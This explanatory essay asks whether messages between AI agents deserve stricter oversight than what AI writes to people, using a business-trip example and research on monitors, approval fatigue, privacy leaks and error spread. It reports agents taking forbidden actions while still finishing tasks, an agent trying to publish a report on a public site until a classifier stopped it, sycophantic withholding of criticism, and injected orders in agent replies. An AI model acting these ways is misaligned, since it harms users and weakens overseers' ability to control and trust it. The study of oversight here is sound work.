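# Should messages between AI agents be overseen more strictly than what AI says to people?

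## Who reads what an AI system writes

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. For a large task, developers often use an orchestrator agent, which divides up the work, and subagents, which each do a part. These agents have to write to one another to do the task, and usually no person reads what they write. An agent message is anything one agent writes for another to use, whether an instruction, a result or a line in shared notes. Human-facing output is what an AI system writes or says for a person to read or hear.

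Companies that run AI agents can oversee both the agents' messages to people and their messages to each other, using logging, automated checks, blocking and human review. Monitors do much of the automated checking. These are programs, often AI models themselves, that read messages or actions and flag suspicious ones. A plain chatbot writes nearly everything to a person, so there is little to decide about which text to monitor. Once agents write mostly to each other, someone has to decide whether messages that no person reads need more or less oversight than those that people do read.

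### One business trip

Suppose an employee named Dana types a request into her company's travel assistant. She is flying from Lisbon and has to be in Munich for a meeting at nine on Tuesday morning. The hotel can cost at most €180 a night, and everything must be refundable because the client may postpone.

The orchestrator turns this into two instructions, one for a flight subagent and one for a hotel subagent. Only the subagent that receives an instruction reads it. If the orchestrator includes the word "refundable" in the flight instruction but omits it from the hotel one, the hotel subagent can follow its instruction exactly and still book the wrong room. Dana would notice the missing word at once if she saw the instruction.

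The flight subagent searches an airline database and reports a flight, a price and the fare conditions. Only the orchestrator reads this report, which reduces perhaps forty fares to one recommendation. A guess in the report looks exactly like a checked fact, and subagents work under limits that can force them to guess. In the customer-service set-up of *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), the agent that searches the database gets four tool calls and must then report, even if it hasn't finished. A flight subagent under the same rule might call a fare refundable without opening the conditions.

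The hotel subagent writes to a hotel chain's booking agent, and the chain may keep a copy of the message that Dana's employer can neither inspect nor delete. A careless message could reveal that the employer will pay up to €180, which would make a lower price harder to negotiate, or include a passport number that the hotel did not need. The chain's reply may also misstate the cancellation terms or contain a sentence phrased as an order, which the hotel subagent may then obey.

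Both subagents also record the arrival time, the money left, and Dana's preference for aisle seats in a shared trip file. The next reader may be the other subagent a minute later, or an agent that books Dana's next trip in the spring. Any error stays in the file for all of them to read.

Last, the orchestrator tells Dana that it has booked a flight and a hotel, both refundable. Of the eight or so texts that AI systems wrote on her behalf, this is the only one she reads. She can spot a wrong date at a glance, but she can't check the hotel's cancellation terms without opening the booking, and a cheerful confirmation gives her little reason to. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* also has one agent write every message to the customer, because a conversation needs a single point of contact.

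### Kinds of agent message

An orchestrator sends instructions down to subagents, which send results back up. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses this arrangement in its coding tool Claude Code, alongside a looser one in which "teammates" share a task list and write to each other directly. The results subagents return are usually summaries. Anthropic advises users to give subagents jobs that produce a lot of text, such as running tests or going through log files, so that only a summary returns to the orchestrator. This saves money, but it also means that the orchestrator, the subagent's only reader, does not see most of what the subagent saw.

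Shared memory works differently because a note in it is not addressed to anyone in particular. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents used a common database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work, and any or none of them might read a given note.

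Even a message addressed to a specific agent can go unread. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user an agent and had the agents work on everyday joint tasks, such as a group food order. Some orders failed because an agent placed them before reading its messages. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more of the failed orders than rerunning them did. The researchers also saw agents override other users' requests and make unsupported claims about other people. So a message between agents can fail because of its content or because the recipient didn't read it.

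Messages that cross company boundaries need a common format, and two open protocols provide one, each for a different job. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data through a server, which offers material to read, ready-made prompts and functions to run. Agent2Agent (A2A), which *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains for developers, lets one agent delegate work to another. It carries the task and its status, messages about the task, the finished product, and a card describing what an agent can do. On Dana's trip, the flight search would run over MCP and the hotel booking over A2A.

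A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. In one of Ghumare's examples, a planning agent asks an unfamiliar vendor's agent for a driving route. The planner can follow the task from "submitted" to "completed", but it cannot see the vendor agent's model, memory, tools or plan. Dana's employer could log every message entering or leaving its systems and still not know how the hotel's agent arrived at its offer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a related gap. Its specification requires developers to get the user's consent before a tool runs and tells them to distrust descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server, but the protocol itself cannot enforce either rule.

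How much a company can do about this depends on where its agents meet other agents. Solomon (2026), in *When AI agents interact*, summarises research for the Australian AI Safety Institute that groups these encounters by who is in charge. Inside one organisation, the owner sets the rules and can monitor everything. Between organisations, nobody governs all the agents, but the parties can agree on rules, safeguards and points at which a person steps in. On the open web, an agent may meet a sales agent, a pricing bot or something malicious, with no shared rules and no way to check who is behind it. The hotel chain falls in the second group if it has an agreement with Dana's employer, and otherwise in the third.

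### How much there is to read

AI companies measure text in tokens, chunks that average about three-quarters of an English word. In August 2026 Anthropic said that an agent team in Claude Code uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the teammates have to propose a plan before acting. A standard session is also run by an agent, and so already uses far more tokens than a chat. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models, one agent at a time, on 500 software problems and found that a task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code.

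Multiplying the seven by the 1,200 would be a mistake, because the models, tasks and baselines differ. Neither number measures how much there is to read. Most of the tokens that Bai and colleagues counted were input, because the agent feeds the whole history so far back into the model at every step. A monitor that reads each new message once reads far fewer tokens than they counted.

The gap is smaller outside coding. In *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), which tested ways of predicting diagnoses from clinical notes, structured panels of agents used 17,000 to 20,000 tokens per note, compared with about 1,900 for a single model. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), teams under an orchestrator needed 27.7 turns, an overhead of 285%. Teams whose subagents also wrote to each other needed 44.3 turns, an overhead of 515%, and did not perform significantly better. In *Results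 and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), however, lone agents used about 121,000 tokens per run, nearly twice as many as teams did, mainly because they happened to get the wordiest type of task.

Totals across many users point the same way. According to Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, the service OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, counted 7.3 trillion tokens for agents against 1.4 trillion for people, though rereading again makes up most of the agents' share. Output tokens are a better guide, since they count only what the models write. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's agent tool, and worked out how much of the combined output came from Codex in June 2026:

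| Users | Share of output tokens from Codex |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own staff | 99.8% |
| Organisations | 63.3% |
| Individuals | 16.5% |

Fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex, an agent tool, in the preceding four weeks, so most private users still use AI through chat. In organisations, most of the text already comes from Codex. More than a tenth of Codex users ran three or more agents at the same time at some point each week.

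None of these figures counts agent messages separately. The output of an agent tool also includes program code, the model's own reasoning and its reports to the user, and three agents running at once may not write to each other at all. The figures are therefore only upper limits on the volume of agent messages, and probably high ones. Martin's thousand agents wrote around 2 billion output tokens in 28.7 hours, about a third as many as the roughly 6 billion of an earlier run. If all of it were ordinary prose, a person reading 250 words a minute as a full-time job would need about fifty years to read it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes it as plausible that exchanges between agents will one day outnumber all exchanges that involve a person.

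### What "stricter" can mean

Stricter oversight of agent messages can mean different things, one of which is checking more of them. A company could check every message its travel agents send, one in fifty, or only those sent outside the company. Martin's team monitored everything its agents did. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories such as safe and unsafe, checked each command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed every action afterwards. The agents reached their shared database by typing commands, so a note to a teammate went through the same checks.

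"Stricter" can also mean reading messages more closely, which a gate doesn't guarantee. A filter that looks for passport numbers would let through the hotel instruction that lacks the word "refundable". To catch that omission, a monitor would have to compare the instruction with Dana's original request, which takes a more capable model, more text for it to read, or a person.

Strictness can also depend on the threshold for blocking. Most monitors give each item a score, and someone chooses the score at which the system steps in. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes human-facing classifiers for misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that the company set cautiously, knowing they would sometimes catch harmless requests. When one triggers, a different model answers and the user gets a notice.

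A rule might instead require the agents that write the messages to use full sentences in a language people know, avoid private abbreviations and state where their claims come from. This would rule out latent communication, in which agents exchange a model's internal numbers instead of words. The rule would keep it possible for people to check the messages, but would not by itself add any checks.

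Storage, one of the five meanings, matters most after something has gone wrong. By default, Claude Code deletes session files older than 30 days, according to Anthropic's guide to managing costs. If Dana's client postpones after six weeks and the hotel refuses a refund, she will still have the confirmation in her inbox, but under a 30-day rule the instruction that left out "refundable" will be gone. Storage is sometimes a legal duty as well as a choice.

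A company can be strict in one of these ways and lax in another. It might keep every agent message for five years without reviewing any of them, or block any message that seems even slightly suspicious but keep no records.

Two measures of a monitor's performance are recall, the share of harmful items it flags, and the false alarm rate, the share of harmless items it flags. Suppose the travel agents send 1,000 messages in a week, of which 10 are harmful, and the monitor flags 8 of the harmful messages and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Its recall is 80% and its false alarm rate is 10%. Someone then has to review 107 flagged messages, 99 of which are harmless. If the company lowers the threshold, the monitor might flag 9 of the harmful messages and 198 of the harmless ones, raising recall to 90% and the false alarm rate to 20%. Catching one more harmful message would then add 99 false alarms.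 Moving the threshold improves one measure but worsens the other, while a better monitor could improve both.

### Three positions

One view is that messages between AI agents should be overseen more strictly than what AI says to people. Another is that what AI says to people should be overseen more strictly. A third is that strictness should depend on what a message could lead to, whether a person or an AI reads it.

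## What human readers catch, and how output harms them

The simplest argument for stricter oversight of agent messages is that people usually don't read them. A person who reads what an AI system writes can object to it, correct it or report it. Without that reader, a monitor has to do the checking. Dana can catch a wrong date in her confirmation, but she can't notice that the word "refundable" is missing from an instruction she never sees.

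The strength of this argument depends on how well human readers catch errors. If Dana misses most of the errors in what she reads, then a message that no person reads loses only a weak check, and her confirmation needs monitoring nearly as much as the instruction does. The argument also assumes that agent messages contain faults that don't show up in the final output. And it treats Dana only as a checker, although a bad answer can also hurt her.

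### Catching a wrong answer

Automation bias is psychologists' term for accepting a machine's answer too readily. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured it with puzzles whose intuitive answer is usually wrong. In their three experiments, 1,372 people could consult a chatbot and did so on more than half of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and a confident wrong one on others. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

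Most people who asked the chatbot did what it suggested. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, the 359 participants in one experiment followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that half of the 450 people in the third experiment got a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether each answer was right. The bonus and feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, but they still accepted more than half of it.

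Professionals can do just as badly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested rating beside each image, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On those 12, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, down from 79.7%. The most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

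Other experiments found much less automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy and members of the public made an identification on their own, then saw AI advice and could change their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI help and gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of them, about 7%. Time pressure didn't make these switches more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

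The 7% is low partly because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right, so there was no error to catch. It probably also matters that people in both of these experiments committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot first. Dana's situation is like theirs, since she gets her confirmation without having looked for a hotel herself.

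Having a stake in the answer also seems to matter. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on questions they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts working on tasks from their own field. But the radiologists were experts too, so expertise isn't always enough.

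Effort also affects how many errors people correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people could correct an AI system's suggested annotations. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they thought well of AI. People are least reliable at catching errors where checking takes longest, as it does for Dana's cancellation terms.

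### Approving what an agent does

Some agents ask for permission while they work, as a coding agent may do by showing its user a command and waiting for approval before running it. These requests are addressed to people, but they concern the agent's dealings with other systems, so they give some idea of what would happen if people had to approve agent messages.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so you can't tell much from this rate alone about how well users check them. To measure how often people catch harmful commands, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous one partway through each session. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when it appeared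 early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The company's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and let through only 6 that a tester had stopped. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make the classifier the default, and it did not report the classifier's false alarm rate. The testers also worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Data from real use also favor the classifier, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

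The decline over a session fits the hypothesis in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that developers review requests less closely as they pile up. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the wish to keep moving rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, so even a careful user could not have made an informed choice.

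Asking people only about the cases they consider important doesn't solve this either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which people wrote rules in advance, including rules that told the agent to ask for approval. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 actions that overstepped the task and still went ahead.

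Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. The 39% does not measure recall, because users may reject a plan that contains no error when they prefer another approach. But people can compare a plan with what they wanted. Dana would probably reject a plan that included a non-refundable room, and she would probably approve a request to submit a hotel's booking form. *From Delegation to Action Approval* therefore suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, as well as asking about single actions.

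If people had to approve every agent message, they would probably approve most of them with little scrutiny. People also don't always act on the messages they see. Staff saw the message board that agents were using at OpenAI in 2026 but did not escalate it.

### The same fault in messages and in output

The agent that receives a message also reads it, but it is doubtful that it makes a good checker. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took multiple-choice questions that four recent models could answer correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong answer, and varied where the claim came from. A user's opinion swayed the models less than an apparently credible source did, and a lookup tool's result was especially persuasive. A subagent's report reaches the orchestrator in much the same form as a tool result, so the orchestrator may accept it just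 as easily.

The best evidence on whether messages between agents contain faults that don't appear in the output comes from a study of private data. For *AgentLeak* (2026), El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah wrote 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and company administration, such as scheduling a patient's follow-up appointment. Each task came with a set of private facts, typically 29, and needed about three of them. Five models did each task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker. The researchers counted a leak whenever a text contained a private fact that the task didn't need, even if the text was a message between the two agents. This gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs. The table shows the share of two-agent runs with a leak in each place.

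| Model | Final output | Agent messages | Clean output, but a leak in messages or memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

Some text leaked in 68.9% of El Yagoubi and colleagues' runs, and a check on the output alone would miss about 60% of those runs. The paper says such a check misses 41.7% of violations, but 41.7% is a share of all runs, including those without any leak.

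The share differs a lot between models. It is about 88% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose output leaked the least, and about 45% for GPT-4o-mini, whose output was among those that leaked the most. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but a model that leaked little in its output clearly could still leak in its messages. Dana might trust her travel assistant because it never mentions anything private to her, even while its agents send each other her passport number.

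El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish sharing more data than the task needs, raising the risk of a later breach, and letting an outsider see the data. They measured only the first, so these leaks are mostly not breaches in the ordinary sense, though oversharing can break data protection rules even if no outsider ever sees the data. The result also depends on the tasks. On a smaller, attack-free set of tasks that the researchers picked to strain defences, final outputs leaked in 48% of runs and internal channels in 31%. Dividing the work also had a benefit, since single agents leaked in 43.2% of their final outputs and teams in 27.2%.

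Newer models leak less, but their messages can still leak more than the information they gather for the answer. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested systems of agents shared by teams of colleagues. It counted a private or irrelevant fact as leaked if an agent passed it on in any of three runs. When GPT-5.6 Sol agents had a coordinator and a strong instruction to protect privacy, their messages leaked 15.9% of these facts, and the information they gathered for the answer contained 8.0%. Without a coordinator, the figures were 9.0% and 4.4%. This comparison is weaker than AgentLeak's because the researchers checked the gathered information, not the finished text.

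Shared notes were worse than messages. When Gupta and colleagues gave the coordinated agents a common memory, the agents sent fewer than half as many messages, and those messages leaked somewhat less. But 34.1% of the facts that a team member should not have seen went into the common memory, where that person's agent could read them. A company that monitored only the messages would see less leakage and miss the facts exposed in the memory.

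Such leaks are hard to spot because they look relevant. In one example from Gupta and colleagues, a worker called Avi has an oncology appointment from 10 to 11. His coworkers need to know that he is busy, but not why. Across the models and set-ups, agents passed on 35.9% of private details that came attached to a useful fact, but only 1.6% of personal facts unrelated to the task. To catch these leaks, a monitor therefore has to know what the task requires, as it would to notice the missing "refundable".

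Private facts can also leak a little at a time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the other side's agent can infer them from a pattern of refusals and concessions, so checking each message separately only partly helps. If Dana's hotel subagent accepts €178 and turns down €185, the hotel's agent has a good idea of her limit, although no message contained it.

Still, a filter can catch much of what a reader would have caught, and more. In AgentLeak, a filter on the final output cut leaks there from 48% to 1% but left leaks in the internal channels at 31%. In a separate test of 120 tasks, El Yagoubi and colleagues put a similar filter on messages and memory, and internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The agents also completed fewer tasks, 73.9% instead of 78.6%, mostly because some of them no longer received facts they needed.

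A good result can hide forbidden actions as well as problems with private data. In *SINGED* (2026), agents took a forbidden action in 167 of 1,500 runs and completed the task in all 167, so a person who looked only at the result would have seen nothing wrong.

### When the reader is the one harmed

Flattery shows the opposite pattern, appearing mainly when a model writes to the person concerned. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, took 200 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They gave each post to seven models twice, first as a stranger's story to comment on and then as a user's own message. In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the others to convict. One model called this behaviour highly unethical and possibly illegal when it read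 the post as a stranger's story. When it replied to the juror, it said the experience must have been surprising and noted that jurors should be impartial.

All seven models did this often. When the narrator was the user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7% of the critical judgements it had made about the stranger, GPT-5 withheld 40.6% and Llama 3.3 withheld 46.3%. Changes in the other direction were rare. Most models withheld more when they knew the user was in a bad state, especially if the user was lonely or distressed. Knowing the user's mood raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of withholding by 17 to 25 percentage points on this forum. Often the model avoided taking a position rather than approving of what the user had done.

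Part of the gap may come from the study's design. The researchers asked the models to comment on the stranger's story, but the user's message contained only the post, so the models may have held back partly because nobody had asked for a verdict. Li and colleagues also measured only what models wrote, not what people did afterwards. If the gap is real, it matters for oversight, because one agent's message to another about the juror would resemble the stranger's story and would probably contain the honest judgement. A monitor that read only agent messages would not see the flattery in the reply to the user.

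Shapira and colleagues found no such effect on questions of fact. They told models either that the user would see the answer, or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief shifted the models towards the wrong answer about equally in both cases. This suggests that the models treat the user's belief as evidence, rather than agreeing in order to please. However, the researchers also told the models that only factual correctness counted, which would reduce any tendency to please. Together, the two experiments suggest that a human audience matters more when a model judges the user than when it answers a factual question.

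A user's mood can also affect how accurate a model's answers are. Li and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) in which signs of sadness from a user made models less accurate and more likely to agree with the user's false beliefs, especially when the models had been trained to sound warm. A distressed person may therefore get a worse answer than a calm person would, at a time when they are less able to question it. Chatbot laws partly reflect this concern.

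AI output can harm even a calm reader. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people whose chatbot gave wrong answers did worse than people with no chatbot, and didn't seem to notice. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) says that access to the chatbot made people more confident even when about half of its answers were wrong. People who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who enjoyed working problems out were less likely to. So the people bad output harms most tend to be those who catch the fewest errors. Wharton also warns that workers who routinely defer to AI may lose the ability to reason without it. That would make them worse at checking its output over time, but the experiments were too short to test this.

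### What a reader changes

A human reader affects both the chance that an error is caught and the harm it does. In the experiments that planted errors, people caught between about one in seven and a little under half. Of 100 such errors, roughly 55 to 86 would remain in output that people read, and all 100 would remain in messages that nobody reads. A monitor as good as Anthropic's classifier would leave 11 in either. The lack of a reader is therefore a reason to monitor agent messages, but a poor reason to leave human-facing output unmonitored. These experiments mostly gave people one chance to catch each error, whereas Dana has several days before her flight and may yet open the booking.

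How a human reader affects harm depends on the fault. Flattery does nearly all of its harm through the person who reads it, and that person is unlikely to detect it because they see only the softened version. Li and colleagues could see what the models had left out only because they also had the version about a stranger. For flattery, then, human-facing output needs the stricter check.

The harm an agent's actions cause depends little on whether a person reads its messages. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, until the classifier stopped it. The report would have been just as public if a person had read the messages beforehand, and Dana's non-refundable room would cost the same. In such cases a human reader can only help, so the case for a monitor is stronger for messages between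 agents, which have no human reader.

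## How errors pass from one agent to the next

An error in a message between agents spreads further than an error in an answer to a person, which usually stops with that person. The agent that receives the message builds on it and repeats the error in new messages. Because one bad message can introduce errors into many later ones, there would be a reason to check agent messages even if people caught every error they read.

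Suppose the flight subagent finds a fare of €210 and runs out of tool calls before it can read its conditions. The airline's other fares were refundable, so the subagent reports this one as refundable too. The orchestrator chooses it over a €240 fare whose conditions the subagent did check, and writes "flight refundable" in the trip file. A week later Dana asks what it would cost to postpone the trip. Another agent reads the file and answers that she can cancel the flight for free.

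Only the subagent's own record shows that it never opened the conditions. Its report left that out, the trip file kept two words of the report, and the answer to Dana agrees with the file. A monitor that read only the answer would find nothing wrong. To find the error, it would have to check with the airline or compare the subagent's report with the record of what the subagent looked up.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real case in which a chain of agents estimated probabilities, and the later agents committed to a confident number without checking that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. Such an error may not stop the run. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, faulty runs often finish without a crash or other clear error signal.

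### Five agents in a row

Suppose five agents work one after another, and each does its part correctly 95% of the time. All five succeed in 0.95⁵, or 77%, of runs, and the other 23% contain at least one error. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, apply the same formula to longer chains. If each step is right 99% of the time, ten steps all succeed in 90% of runs and a hundred steps in only 37%. (They work for Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, but the formula is standard.)

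Suppose the company adds a monitor that catches 80% of errors, and someone fixes every error it flags. The company can run the monitor after every agent or once at the end.

| Checks | Runs with an undetected error |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6% |
| After every agent, 80% recall | 4.9% |
| Once at the end, 80% recall | 4.5% |
| Once at the end, 50% recall | 11.3% |

If each agent makes an error 5% of the time and the monitor misses a fifth of those errors, checking after every agent leaves an undetected error at 1% of steps. Over five steps, 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of runs contain an undetected error. With a single check at the end, the monitor misses a fifth of the 22.6% of runs that went wrong, which is 4.5% of all runs. For *n* agents with error rate *p* and a monitor with recall *r*, the share of runs with an undetected error is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))ⁿ with a check after every agent and (1 −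 *r*)(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) with a single check at the end.

The single check does slightly better because about 2% of runs contain more than one error. The check at the end only has to detect that such a run is faulty, while the checks along the way have to catch every error in it. So if errors are as easy to see at the end as when the agents made them, the four extra checks don't help. They also add false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 10%, five checks would interrupt 41% of faultless runs, compared with 10% for one check.

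But if the final check's recall falls below about 78%, checking after every agent leaves fewer errors than checking at the end, and at 50% it leaves fewer than half as many.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later agent corrects them. Agents that run on the same model probably make some of the same mistakes, which would concentrate the errors in fewer runs. But a monitor that runs on the same model might miss those mistakes, so its recall on them could be well below 80%.

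### When to check before the end

Some errors become harder to spot as work moves along the chain. While the subagent has the fare page open, a monitor can see at a glance whether the €210 fare is refundable. By the time Dana gets her answer, the monitor would have to find the booking again, and it would have no particular reason to check that detail rather than any other.

Other errors become visible only at the end. A flight that lands at 23:50 and a hotel whose front desk closes at 22:00 are each fine alone but don't work together. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that accidents can arise between parts that each work as designed, so checks on each part can't replace a check on the whole. The final check can also be nearly perfect. In Martin's project, a computer could check the finished proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so a helper's mathematical mistake could waste time but would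 not survive in the result.

A check at the end can come too late to prevent harm. Once the hotel subagent has sent a passport number to the hotel chain or paid for a non-refundable room, a monitor can only report it. The check has to come before the action, and it matters much less which step it follows.

Late checks also waste work. In 100 runs of the five-agent chain, the agents make about 25 errors. Monitors after every agent catch about 20 of them, and the agents redo one step for each, or about 20 steps in total. A single monitor at the end catches about 18 faulty runs. If it can't tell where the error arose, the agents have to redo all five steps of each run, or about 90 steps in total. The extra work hardly matters for a flight search, but it would matter if each step took a day of computing.

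### Teams that spread errors and teams that correct them

Most teams of agents don't form a simple chain, and the agents can correct as well as mislead each other. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how errors spread in such teams much as epidemiologists model the spread of a disease. In each round of messages, an agent with an error has a chance β of passing it to each agent that reads its messages, and a chance δ of dropping it. While few agents have the error, it spreads if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads messages from the same number of teammates, ρ is that number.

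Suppose a team has five agents, an error has a 10% chance of passing along each link, and an agent has a 30% chance of dropping it. If each agent reads messages from all four others, βρ is 0.4, which is above the drop rate of 0.3, so the error spreads. If each reads messages from only two, βρ is 0.2 and the error dies out. In this model, a team can contain an error by having agents read fewer of each other's messages, as well as by checking more.

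The model's curves closely matched how errors spread in real teams of several shapes, although the researchers fitted its parameters to those same teams. Errors took over faster in teams where everything passed through a central agent than in decentralised ones. That seems to contradict *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which reports that teams with a central orchestrator contain errors best. This second study ran nine models (three each from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.0–2.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7–4.5 families) as single agents and in four kinds of team. The tasks covered web browsing, finance, planning, office work, software and command-line jobs. The study tested 260 combinations in all, and every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and computing budget.

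| Arrangement | Who reads the agents' messages | "Error amplification" | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No other agent | 1.0 | 53.4% |
| Independent | No other agent; a last step joins the answers | 17.2 | 63.0% |
| Decentralised | All the other agents | 7.8 | 52.3% |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator and some other agents | 5.1 | 54.8% |
| Centralised | The orchestrator | 4.4 | 53.7% |

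The 17.2 can't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because a single agent already fails more than half the time. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes the 17.2 beside a theorem that also rules out this reading. If agents work on separate parts and any surviving error spoils the result, a team of *n* agents fails at most *n* times as often as one agent does at its own part, so the limit for the independent teams, which had three agents, would be three times.

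The amplification figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run. The differences in failure rates are much smaller. Independent teams failed about 18% more often than single agents, and the other teams' failure rates were within 3% of the single-agent rate. Once the researchers allowed for other differences between the arrangements, error amplification on its own did not significantly predict success.

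Still, the teams whose agents never wrote to each other did worst. Their agents left out facts they needed at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 8.3% in teams with an orchestrator, which could notice a gap in one report by comparing it with the others. But messages also spread rounding errors between agents, so numerical mistakes were most common in the hybrid teams, at 26.4% compared with 18.3% under an orchestrator alone. Coordination failures were also most common in the hybrid teams, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% under an orchestrator alone.

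An orchestrator can therefore stop a subagent's error by comparing the reports it receives. But if it accepts a wrong report, its next instructions carry the error to the whole team, which would explain why errors spread so fast through a central agent. For Dana's employer, this makes the orchestrator's instructions and the shared trip file better places for a strict check than a report on one fare, which only one agent reads.

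### What goes wrong between agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that about 32% of the failures they identified arose between agents. They collected records of 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, which are software kits for building agent teams. Six expert annotators helped them draw up a list of 14 types of failure, and a language model then labelled the runs. About 44% of the failures came from the design of the system, for example when an agent disobeyed the task specification, and about 24% came from checking the work badly or stopping too soon.

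The 32% overstates the role of messages because 13.2 percentage points of it are cases in which an agent's actions didn't match its own reasoning, which can happen with only one agent. Of the remaining 19 points, 7.4 come from agents drifting off the task and 6.8 from agents failing to ask about something unclear. Agents ignored what another agent had told them in 1.9% of failures and withheld information in 0.8%.

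Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, reread some of the runs with a failure between agents and found even fewer misunderstandings. In 258 of the first 423 runs, the "other agent" was a program that only ran the first agent's code, so there was no second agent to misunderstand. In a further 242 runs, they found 39 clear cases in which one agent failed to take account of what another knew or needed. In one, an agent operating Spotify needed an access token, but its supervisor offered account passwords. The figure of 39 is an undercount because they kept only cases in which the record showed what the agent should have done instead.

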